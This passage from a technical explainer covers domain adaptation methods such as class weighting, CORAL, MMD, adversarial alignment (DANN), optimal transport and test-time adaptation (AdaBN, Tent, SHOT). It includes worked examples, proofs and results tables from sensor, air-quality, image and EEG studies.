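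If one class is rare in the refitting set, the last layer may need class weights too. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes, for example 4 when the rare class makes up 20%. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when labelled examples are scarce relative to features. For d features, n examples and a rare class with share π, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

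$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{d}{n}.$$

With 512 features, 2,560 examples and π = 0.2, δ is 0.2 and the weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. With 1,280 examples or fewer, δ is at least 0.4 and no finite weight makes the two classes' errors equal. The formula assumes a squared-error loss and normally distributed features, but Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs, where smaller refitting sets needed larger weights. In their theory, weighting also gave lower errors than discarding examples from the common class, because discarding leaves fewer examples per feature. A clinic may not want equal errors for both classes, since the lowest overall error depends on how common the disease is there.

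Refitting the last layer can only use what the frozen layers pass on, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that point. If the tint was enough to classify most of the training images, the last layer may never have received a clear signal for subtle lesions, and refitting it would not help. Hameed and colleagues instead refit the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-served group on several standard tests. This method still cannot recover a signal that the network never extracted.

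## Training representations that look the same in both domains

Importance weights can't help when the source data contain nothing like the target inputs, as when the old camera records in greyscale and the new one in colour. Developers can instead retrain the network's earlier layers so that similar objects produce similar representations whichever camera recorded them. This is a form of unsupervised domain adaptation. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) note in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that researchers have reported strong results with this approach on problems where importance weights would be infinite.

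### A bound on the target error

The approach rests on a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a task with two possible answers, every classifier f satisfies

$$R_T(f)\;\le\;R_S(f)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda .$$

The first term is the source error, which the developer can measure with source labels. The divergence d describes how differently the two domains treat the classifiers under consideration. Take any two of these classifiers, f and f′, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap:

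$$d=2\max_{f,f'}\left|\Pr_S[f\neq f']-\Pr_T[f\neq f']\right| .$$

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{f'}\left[R_S(f')+R_T(f')\right].$$

The proof takes three steps. Let f* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If f is wrong on a target input, then either f* is also wrong there or f disagrees with f*. So $R_T(f)\le R_T(f^*)+\Pr_T[f\neq f^*]$.
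2. By the definition of d, the two classifiers disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_S[f\neq f^*]\le R_S(f)+R_S(f^*)$.

The target error is at most the sum of the source error, the largest difference between domains in how often two classifiers disagree, and the best joint classifier's combined error on both domains. Suppose a watch model misclassifies 5% of source windows, disagreement rates differ by at most 10 points, and the best joint classifier misclassifies 2% of source windows and 3% of target windows. Then the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 5 = 20%.

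Since developers only have samples, the full theorem adds an allowance for chance,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs per domain, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. A linear classifier on ten features has v = 11. With 10,000 inputs per domain and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.6, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Developers mostly use the bound as a guide to what training should reduce.

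The divergence can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that it is enough to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this domain classifier is right on a share a of equally many inputs from each domain, the estimate is

$$\hat d = 2(2a-1).$$

Napoli and Borin measured half of this, 2a − 1, as the separability between sets of phone recordings. With their average of 0.912 for different body positions, the bound would allow a target error 91 percentage points above the source error, which is no useful guarantee. But the bound gives only a worst case, and a model can do much better when the differences between the domains don't matter for the task.

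A weak domain classifier underestimates the divergence. Suppose all source readings of a feature lie between −1 and 1, while half the target readings lie below −1 and half above 1. A classifier with one threshold gets at most 75% right, but a classifier with two thresholds separates the domains perfectly. The domain classifier must be able to identify the inputs on which any two candidate classifiers disagree. Ben-David and colleagues note that a network with two hidden units can do this for linear candidates.

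The remaining term, λ, depends on target labels, so developers can't measure it and usually assume it is small.

### Ways to shrink the divergence

The bound applies to representations as well as to raw inputs. If g is the part of the network that computes the representation and f is the final classifier, training can reduce the two measurable terms together:

$$\min_{g,f}\; R_S(f\circ g)+\kappa\,D\big(P_S(g(x)),\,P_T(g(x))\big).$$

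D is some distance between the two sets of representations, and κ sets how strongly training pulls them together. The main methods differ in their choice of D.

**Matching covariances.** CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is the simplest. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, look for a matrix A that gives the source features the same covariance matrix as the target features:

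$$\min_A \lVert A^\top C_S A - C_T\rVert^2,\qquad A=C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}.$$

The factor $C_S^{-1/2}$ removes the source correlations and $C_T^{1/2}$ puts in the target ones. With a single feature, covariance is variance. If it is 4 in the source and 9 in the target, then A = 3/2, and a source value of 2 becomes 3. In practice, Sun and colleagues add 1 to each variance to keep the calculation stable, which makes A = √(10/5), or about 1.41, in this example.

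With several features, CORAL also aligns the correlations between them. Suppose step rhythm and movement intensity rise together among the training volunteers but are unrelated among the new wearers. CORAL removes this difference, which rescaling each feature separately would not. According to *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), which introduced the method, this transformation is the only computation needed for adaptation. For 4,096 features and a few thousand images, it takes less than a minute on a laptop.

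CORAL converts the training data to resemble the target data, then trains a new classifier on it. Signal-conversion methods instead convert the target data to resemble the training data and keep the old model. Sun and colleagues found that moving source features towards the target worked better than the reverse, perhaps because the classifier then learns from both the source labels and the structure of the target data. A later version, Deep CORAL, adds the difference between the source and target covariances to a network's training loss, so the network learns a nonlinear transformation.

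**Maximum mean discrepancy.** Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still look nothing alike. One feature might always be +1 or −1, for example, while another follows a bell curve. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, and compares the average similarity within each domain with the average similarity between them:

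$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}[k(t,t')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)],$$

where s and s′ are source representations and t and t′ are target ones. With $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2}$, if every source value is 0 and every target value is 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. If the target values move to 0.1, it falls to 0.02. The choice of kernel determines which differences count. Sun and colleagues point out that a quadratic kernel gives an objective similar to CORAL's.

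**Adversarial training.** A domain classifier can itself serve as the distance. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train one alongside the main model, in a design called DANN. For a watch, each round works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled source windows and a batch of unlabelled target windows, and compute their representations.
2. Use the final classifier to predict the activity in each source window, and the domain classifier to predict the domain of every window.
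3. Adjust the final classifier to reduce the activity loss $L_y$, and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss $L_d$.
4. Adjust the parameters θ of the layers that compute the representation so as to reduce the activity loss and increase the domain loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\kappa\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where μ is the step size. The minus sign in front of κ makes the training adversarial. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the representation and the domain classifier. It passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so standard training software can do the rest. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

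In the first test of DANN, the source was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but not all of the target, while DANN classified both perfectly. Alignment was easy in this test because both domains had equal class shares and the rotation was modest.

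**Optimal transport.** If a domain classifier separates two domains perfectly, its accuracy is 100% whether they are slightly or very far apart, so accuracy gives training little direction. Optimal transport measures how far apart they are. It treats the two sets of representations as two piles of sand and finds the cheapest way to move one onto the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the best plan:

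$$W=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,t)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert s-t\rVert .$$

A plan γ pairs each source point with one target point, using every point exactly once. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance between paired points under the plan that makes this average smallest. If all source points are at 0 and all target points are at 10, W is 10. If the target points move to 1, W falls to 1. A developer can use this best plan to move labelled source examples to the target domain and train a model on them, or can add W to the training loss.

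MMD and the Wasserstein distance belong to the same family of distances, described in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Each distance in the family is the largest difference between a function's average on the source and its average on the target, among a permitted set of functions. For MMD the permitted functions are those with a bounded norm under the kernel, and for the Wasserstein distance they are those whose slope never exceeds 1.

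### Air sensors and brain recordings

*Efficient Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Regression for Spatial-Temporal Sensor Fusion* (Faghih Niresi, Nejjar and Fink, 2024) compared several of these methods on low-cost air-quality sensors in two Italian towns, Monte Cucco and Osio Sotto. At each site, sensors for ozone, nitrogen dioxide, temperature and humidity stood next to a government reference station and took hourly readings from June to September 2018. The researchers trained a network to predict the station's values from the sensor readings at one site, then used it at the other, where it received only unlabelled sensor readings.

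They ran a similar test on brain recordings (EEG), training on one person and reconstructing a missing channel for another. The table gives root mean squared errors in the units of each quantity:

| Method | Ozone, Osio Sotto to Monte Cucco | Ozone, Monte Cucco to Osio Sotto | NO₂, Osio Sotto to Monte Cucco | NO₂, Monte Cucco to Osio Sotto | EEG channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.4 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 22.0 |
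| New normalisation statistics (AdaBN) | 59.4 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 10.1 | 19.8 |
| CORAL | 47.7 | 39.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 21.4 |
| MMD | 37.1 | 26.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial (AdaGCN) | 24.0 | 25.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 12.1 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the ozone error in both transfer directions. For nitrogen dioxide, where the source-only model already did fairly well, the gains were small, and AdaBN made one direction much worse. Of the methods that align representations, CORAL helped least with ozone, possibly because two domains can have equal covariances but different means.

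The errors in the table come from the same target readings that the networks saw, without labels, during training. In a stricter test, the group held out the last 20% of the Monte Cucco data. The ozone error on those later hours was 73.6 with source-only training, 25.5 with MMD and 23.0 with the adversarial method, so the improvement carried over to new readings at the same site.

The EEG result is weaker evidence. It comes from one pair of people, aged 17 and 21. Faghih Niresi and colleagues also write that a faulty cap failed to record the missing channel properly in the second person, so it is unclear what true signal they measured the errors against.

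### Perfectly aligned domains with opposite answers

A network that gave every input the same representation would align any two domains perfectly but be useless, and its high source error would show this. Low source error and good alignment together still don't guarantee low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which a model has both and gets every target answer wrong.

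The inputs in their example are single numbers:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs spread evenly | between −1 and 0 | between 1 and 2 |
| The answer is 1 for inputs | above −½ | below 1½ |
| Representation g(x) | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Representations spread evenly | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| The answer is 1 for representations | above ½ | below ½ |

Before any alignment, one simple rule is right everywhere: answer 1 if x lies between −½ and 1½. The function g then slides both domains onto the same interval, where no distance can tell them apart. But at every point of that interval, the source answer is now the opposite of the target answer. Whatever a classifier predicts there, it is wrong in exactly one domain, so

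$$R_S(f\circ g)+R_T(f\circ g)=1\quad\text{for every } f .$$

A classifier that is perfect on the source is therefore wrong on the whole target.

The Ben-David bound still holds here. For classifiers that output 1 inside some interval, the original inputs have ½d = 1 and λ = 0, and the aligned representations have ½d = 0 and λ = 1. If the source error is zero, the bound is 1 in both cases. Alignment lowers ½d, which the developer can measure, but raises λ by the same amount, and measuring λ requires target labels.

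Moving a watch to the other wrist flips an axis, which can produce the same situation without any training. If wearers raise and lower the arm equally often, then on either wrist half the readings are +1 g and half are −1 g. The two domains are already aligned, so D is zero and DANN has nothing to correct, even though the source-only model is always wrong.

Even when a good alignment exists, training may find a bad one. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the source data fill the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and the target data fill the other two. Suppose the source label is 0 in the upper left and 1 in the lower right. A network that keeps only the horizontal coordinate predicts the source labels and aligns the domains perfectly, and so does one that keeps only the vertical coordinate. But the two networks give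 opposite answers to every target input, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which is right.

The same paper argues that no method, including this one, can adapt reliably if it assumes only that a good shared representation exists. Some further assumption has to link the target inputs to their answers. Wu and colleagues likewise described guaranteeing that training finds the right alignment as an open problem.

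### When the class shares differ

Alignment also fails in a more ordinary way, the one that can lead an image translator to invent tumours. Suppose again that half of the training patients are sick but only 10% of the new hospital's patients are. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier flags the same share q of patients in both. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5|, and its target error is at least |q − 0.1|. Therefore

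$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;|q-0.5|+|q-0.1|\;\ge\;0.4 .$$

A model with no errors on the source flags half of the new patients as sick, but only 10% of them are, so at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. Calling everyone healthy would be wrong for only 10%. The model does worse because the network has given many healthy patients the representations of sick ones.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers imperfect alignment. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the class shares differ by at least as much as the representations h do, then

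$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(P_S(y),P_T(y))-d_{JS}(P_S(h),P_T(h))\Big)^2 .$$

For shares of 50% and 10% and perfect alignment, this bound is only about 0.07, much looser than the one from the simple counting argument. It is useful because it shows that once the domains are close enough, aligning them further raises the minimum error.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of handwritten and photographed digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. A developer who watched only source accuracy would keep training after target accuracy had peaked.

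Wu and colleagues compared a source-only model with DANN on artificial data with two classes, split 50/50 in the source and 10/90 in the target. The source-only model classified 89.4% of the target correctly. DANN classified 59.1% correctly, just under the 60% maximum, by the counting argument, for a model with no source errors. When the target classes were also balanced, DANN scored above 99%.

They found a similar pattern on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source contained all ten digits, and the target contained either all ten or only half of them:

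| Transfer | Digits in the target | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% |
| | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% |

DANN clearly beat the source-only model on both transfers with balanced targets but lost to it on three of the four with unbalanced targets. The week of data that Khayami and colleagues recorded from older adults is mostly sitting and standing, so it would also be a strongly unbalanced target.

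### Aligning only in part

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to ask for less. The target representations need to lie where the source has data, but the proportions need not match. They replace exact matching with a limit on the ratio of the two densities:

$$\frac{P_T(h)}{P_S(h)}\le 1+\beta\quad\text{for every } h .$$

In the two-hospital example, healthy patients make up 90% of the target and 50% of the source, a ratio of 1.8, so β has to be at least 0.8. In each batch, one easy-to-implement version of the method compares the target with only the share 1/(1 + β) of source examples that the domain classifier rates as most target-like. With β = 1, that is half of them, so the source can contain surplus sick patients without training forcing healthy target patients to have similar representations to theirs.

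On the artificial data, this version scored 99.9% for every β that Wu and colleagues tried. Other versions needed a larger β to match it. A version with a relaxed Wasserstein distance, for example, scored 45.7% with β = 0.5, 66.4% with β = 2 and 99.9% with β = 4. On the digits, the gains were uneven. In adaptation from MNIST to USPS, the setting that did best on digits 0–4 (81.0%) scored only 60.8% on digits 5–9, about the same as the source-only model.

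Choosing β requires some idea of how much the class shares have changed. A large β also has a drawback, because Wu and colleagues' bound on target error multiplies the source error by 1 + β. With β = 0.8, a source error of 5% adds 9 percentage points to the bound.

The method also needs an assumption that excludes reversed answers like those in Zhao's example. Wu and colleagues assume that the target inputs form clusters, that everything in a cluster has the same label, and that each cluster overlaps with the source data. If the source contains slow and medium walking and the target contains medium and fast walking, the medium walks connect the two. A continuous function can't split a connected cluster between two separate regions, so the fast walks must land in the same region as the medium ones. Nothing connects greyscale images to colour ones in this way, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge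 that their guarantee doesn't cover completely separate domains, although alignment sometimes works there.

### Weighting the classes before aligning

If the class shares differ between domains, the developer can correct for this before aligning them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give every source example of class y the weight $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$ and align the weighted source with the target. For the two hospitals, sick patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8. The weighted source is then 10% sick, like the target, and exact alignment no longer makes errors unavoidable.

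The target shares come from the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues, with the estimate updated after every pass through the data. But where Lipton's group assumes that the inputs of each class look the same in both domains, Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume this only of the representations:

$$P_S(h\mid y)=P_T(h\mid y)\quad\text{for every class } y .$$

Generalised label shift is the assumption that, within each class, the network's representations have the same distribution in both domains. Images of tumours from two scanners, for example, can look quite different as long as the network's representations of them have the same distribution. If the assumption holds, the model's error rates on the source and target domains add up to at most twice its error rate on its worst source class.

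The group tested the method by discarding 70% of the source images for half the classes. The first row below is a transfer from computer-generated to real images, and the second is the average over twelve transfers in Office-Home, a collection of object pictures in four styles:

| | Source-only | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated to real images | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
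| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

In a separate test on digits, weighting only the alignment loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. This supports the explanation that the alignment had caused the errors. Across 100 artificial digit tasks, the weighted version beat DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average, and its advantage grew with the difference in class shares. The reported figures are each method's best test accuracy during training, which a hospital without target labels could not identify. This especially favours plain DANN, because its accuracy declines after its peak.

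The method is somewhat circular. The estimated weights are correct if each class has matching representations in the two domains, but training uses those weights to try to produce that match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the estimate stops changing once the source error is zero and the weighted domains match, but they don't prove that it stops at the true shares. In the example of the watch on the other wrist, the method would correctly estimate equal shares but fail to detect a model that reverses every answer.

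### Aligning class by class

Another remedy is to align each class separately, so that walking on the new watch matches walking on the old one. The target data has no labels, so these methods use the model's predictions instead. The best-known example is the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose domain classifier receives the representation multiplied by each class probability. If the model assigns a window with representation h a 90% probability of walking and 10% of standing, the classifier receives (0.9h, 0.1h), so it mostly compares the window with source windows of walking.

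CDAN works if most of the predictions on the target are already right. If a model calls sick patients healthy on a new scanner, CDAN pulls their representations towards those of healthy patients in the source, which reinforces the mistake. CDAN also has trouble when class shares differ between the source and the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended Zhao's lower bound to CDAN, and in their digit experiments its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.2% when they unbalanced the source. DANN fell further, from 93.2% to 83.2%, so using the predictions gave some protection. Adding class weights brought CDAN back to 93.2%.

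After alignment, a model can have good average accuracy and still do poorly on some classes. *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CDAN classified 68.0% of Office-Home images correctly on average, but only 20.3% in the five worst classes of each transfer. In the transfer from product photographs to clip art, accuracy on the five worst classes was 3.5%.

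Their remedy gives more weight in the source training loss to classes that the model rarely predicts on the target, and adds a penalty that pushes the average target prediction towards those classes. Accuracy on the five worst classes rose to 26.8%, while overall accuracy hardly changed (67.9%). The method assumes that the model is neglecting any class it rarely predicts. But in a clinic, a diagnosis may be rare in the predictions because the disease is rare, and the penalty would then create false alarms.

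### Predicting a quantity

Regression models predict a number instead of a class, which makes them more sensitive to the scale of the representation. If the final layer computes w · h and a new sensor makes every feature in h 10% larger, a classifier that uses only the sign of the result gives the same answer, but an ozone estimate of 100 becomes 110.

Alignment can correct such an error, but it can also remove a real difference. Suppose the average ozone level is 60 at the source site and 100 at the target site. If the representations have identical distributions, the model's average prediction is the same at both sites, so its mean absolute errors at the two sites add up to at least 40. The same problem occurs in classification when the class shares differ between domains.

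DARE-GRAM, a method designed for regression, aligns only the part of the data that determines how a regression model is fitted. Put the representations of a batch into a matrix H, with one row per window and one column per feature. The least-squares weights for the final layer are

$$w=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top y .$$

The Gram matrix $H^\top H$ records the size of each feature and how features vary together. The developer can compute its inverse in both domains without labels, and train the network to make the two inverses similar. The idea is that a regression layer fitted to one domain should then also suit the other.

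A batch often has fewer windows than features, and then the Gram matrix has no inverse. DARE-GRAM uses a pseudoinverse, which is slow to compute for large networks. Faghih Niresi and colleagues instead add a small constant α to the diagonal:

$$G^{-1}=(H^\top H+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

Their method, TikUDA, then adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is sin(φ/2) for each angle φ between matching columns of the two inverse matrices. At 10 degrees this is 0.087, compared with 0.015 for the more usual 1 − cos φ, so small misalignments still add noticeably to the loss. The second, for scale, is the squared difference between the two domains' largest eigenvalues, which measure the size of the features along their main direction.

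For ozone, TikUDA reduced the error to 20.4 at Monte Cucco and 21.9 at Osio Sotto, compared with 22.0 and 22.4 for DARE-GRAM and 24.0 and 25.5 for adversarial training. For nitrogen dioxide, DARE-GRAM was slightly better than TikUDA in both directions. The reported errors don't include the variation between training runs, so the ranking of TikUDA and DARE-GRAM is uncertain, but both beat the general-purpose methods in all four air-quality transfers. On the EEG task, DARE-GRAM had a higher error (13.8) than MMD (12.2) and adversarial training (12.1), while TikUDA was about level with those two at 12.0.

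Most of the gain on ozone came from matching the scale of the features. In units normalised to the source data, the error at Monte Cucco was 0.255 for the source-only model, 0.202 with the angle penalty alone, 0.096 with the scale penalty alone, and 0.087 with both. Adversarial training reached 0.103, slightly worse than the scale penalty alone, which matches a single number per domain. This suggests that the two sites differed mainly in the overall size of the features.

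The scale penalty assumes that the features should be about equally large in both places. This is reasonable for two Italian towns in the same summer. But if a factory next to the target site doubled the real pollution, the penalty would push the network to shrink the resulting difference in feature size, and the model would probably underestimate the pollution there.

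## Updating the model on unlabelled data while it is in use

Aligning representations requires the labelled source data, which can be large. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) mentions an image benchmark whose source data take up 7.9 gigabytes, compared with 0.17 gigabytes for a model trained on them. Test-time adaptation does not need the source data. Some methods update only the normalisation statistics, and others retrain most of the network.

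### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The simplest method is AdaBN (adaptive batch normalisation). In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) propose that a network stores what it has learned about the classes in its weights and what is particular to the domain in its normalisation statistics. To test the claim about the statistics, they ran photographs from two collections through one network in batches of 64 and recorded the mean and variance of every signal in a layer. A linear classifier trained on these numbers identified almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

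AdaBN therefore discards the source statistics and computes new ones. If a signal takes the values $u_1,\dots,u_n$ on n target inputs, then

$$\mu_T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,\qquad \sigma_T^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\mu_T)^2 .$$

The new statistics replace the source μ and σ, while the scale γ, the shift β and all the weights stay the same. They are calculated one layer at a time, in order, because each layer's statistics depend on the previous layer's output. Li's group also considered correcting the correlations between signals, as CORAL does, but a batch usually has too few examples for that.

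The benefit was small on ordinary photographs. Across six transfers between images from an online shop, a webcam and a digital SLR camera, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy improved in three transfers and fell by half a percentage point or less in the other three.

Re-estimation also removes real differences between the domains, as matching the mean and spread of the raw signal does. This may be why AdaBN raised the nitrogen dioxide error in one of Faghih Niresi and colleagues' air-quality transfers.

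### Making the predictions more confident

Tent, by Wang and colleagues, re-estimates the statistics and then also tunes γ and β. It has no labels to tune them with, so it uses the entropy of the predictions instead:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class c. The entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability. With two classes it is highest, at 0.69, when each gets half. On corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, which is the reason for using entropy as a stand-in for the missing labels.

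For each batch, Tent works as follows:

1. Run the batch through the network, re-estimating μ and σ at every layer, and output the predictions.
2. Compute the mean entropy of those predictions and how it would change with each γ and β.
3. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch on.

These are error rates in per cent:

| Test | Source-only | New statistics only | Tent |
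|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes, heavily corrupted | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, heavily corrupted | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Trained on house numbers, used on handwritten digits | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Trained on handwritten digits, used on house numbers | 71.3 | – | 79.8 |

The corruptions include the kind of damage that a failing sensor might cause, and most of the improvement on them came from the new statistics alone. In the last row, Tent increased the error of a model that was already wrong on 71% of its inputs, probably because it made the model more confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Methods that could still use the source data reduced the error on this transfer to between 38.7% and 45.5%.

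### Training on the model's own answers

SHOT, by Liang and colleagues, retrains all the layers that compute the representation and freezes the final layer. The frozen layer is the only remaining record of where the source classes lay, so the target representations have to move to where it expects them. The training loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}[H(p)]-H(\bar p)-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_{\hat y}] .$$

The first term makes each prediction confident. In the second, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the whole target set, and the minus sign encourages varied predictions. The last term, weighted by η, trains the network on pseudo-labels ŷ, which are derived from the model's own output.

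Liang and colleagues give an example of why the first two terms are not enough. Suppose an image belongs to the second of five classes, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the entropy would push the prediction towards the first class, which is wrong. SHOT instead computes the average representation of each class over the target data, weighting every image by its predicted probability for that class. It then labels each image with the class whose average is nearest, recomputes the averages from those labels, and labels the images again. If the example image resembles the other images of the second class, it gets the right label despite the model's initial prediction.

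On Office-Home, SHOT reached 71.8% accuracy without access to source data, against 67.6% for the best earlier method. It needs a collection of target inputs and repeated training on them, so it suits a hospital with an image archive better than a smartwatch.

For inputs that keep arriving, many methods hold two copies of the network. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) describes the cycle: the teacher copy labels each new input, the student copy trains on those labels, and the teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

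$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow b\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-b)\,\theta_{\text{student}} .$$

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives 0.999 as an example of b. This value protects the teacher from brief mistakes, since a student that goes wrong for ten updates pulls it only about 1% of the way towards the mistake. If the student stays in the same wrong place for 700 updates, the teacher moves about halfway there, so averaging only delays the effect of lasting mistakes.

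### What these updates can repair

Tang also ran these methods on the altered recordings used to test REFIT's choice of correction. The models used one sensor unit with six channels.

| Change to the signal | Source-only | AdaBN | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.880 |
| Offset | 0.337 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.777 |
| Gain | 0.398 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.767 |
| Flipped signs | 0.406 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.572 |
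| Mirror image | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.478 | 0.459 |
| Swapped channels | 0.183 | 0.408 | 0.422 | 0.372 |
| Rotation | 0.196 | 0.343 | 0.353 | 0.306 |

AdaBN recovered all the performance lost to the offsets, even though they were large (0.5 or 1.5 standard deviations per channel). A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the channels, so if each channel shifts by a constant, the sum does too. If the network normalises straight after the filter, as most do, the re-estimated mean removes that constant exactly.

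Gains were harder to correct because Tang alternated them, multiplying one channel by 1.4 or 2.2 and dividing the next by the same factor. With a factor of 2.2, if a filter weights two such channels equally, one now counts 2.2² = 4.84 times as much as the other. New statistics rescale the filter's sum but can't make the two channels count equally again. They would cancel a gain that was the same on every channel, as in the watch that reads 5% high.

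Rotating a sensor moves the information to another axis. Suppose the x axis reads +1 g when the arm hangs down and −1 g when it is raised, while the y axis stays within 0.1 g of zero. If the sensor turns by 90 degrees, the filter that detects posture from x receives only the small fluctuations. With the old statistics, these stay close to the mean and have little effect. With the updated statistics, 0.1 g becomes a full standard deviation, and the network responds to noise as if it were a change of posture. Updating still raised accuracy from 0.196 to 0.343, perhaps because some features, such as the rhythm of steps, show up on any axis. REFIT's correction of the axes raised it to 0.714.

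Tent improved on AdaBN by about a point in every row. SHOT was best when nothing had changed but worse than AdaBN after every injected change, as one would expect of a method that learns from its own predictions. SHOT was also slower, taking 26 to 88 seconds per person on one thread of a server processor, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 seconds for AdaBN.

### Collapse to one class

Low entropy means only that the model is confident. Take a batch of two windows, one of walking and one of standing. The model gives the walking window a 0.9 probability of walking and the standing window 0.4, so both answers are right. Now let training add the same shift to the walking score of every window, which is roughly what changing β can do:

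| Shift | Probability of walking, walking window | Probability of walking, standing window | Mean entropy | Mean entropy with SHOT's variety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| +1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| +3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The mean entropy falls steadily as the model loses the ability to recognise standing, and it approaches zero when the model calls everything walking. Training moves in this direction because the more confident window pulls harder. If s is the score whose softmax gives the probability p, the slope of the entropy is

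$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is −0.20 for the walking window and +0.10 for the standing one. Two equally confident windows of opposite classes would cancel out.

Minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues tune parameters that the whole batch shares. Sharing does make the trivial solution harder to reach, since a shift that helps one window can hurt another, but the example shows that a batch can still collapse. Scaling up all the scores would also bring the entropy to zero, with both answers still correct, so the entropy can't be used to tell that outcome from the collapse.

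SHOT's variety term prevents this here. In the last column, the loss rises with the shift, so training moves away from predicting a single class. However, the term assumes that the classes are about equally common. The older adults in Khayami and colleagues' study mostly sat or stood, so the term would push some correct predictions for them towards running or lying down.

### Small batches and long runs of the same activity

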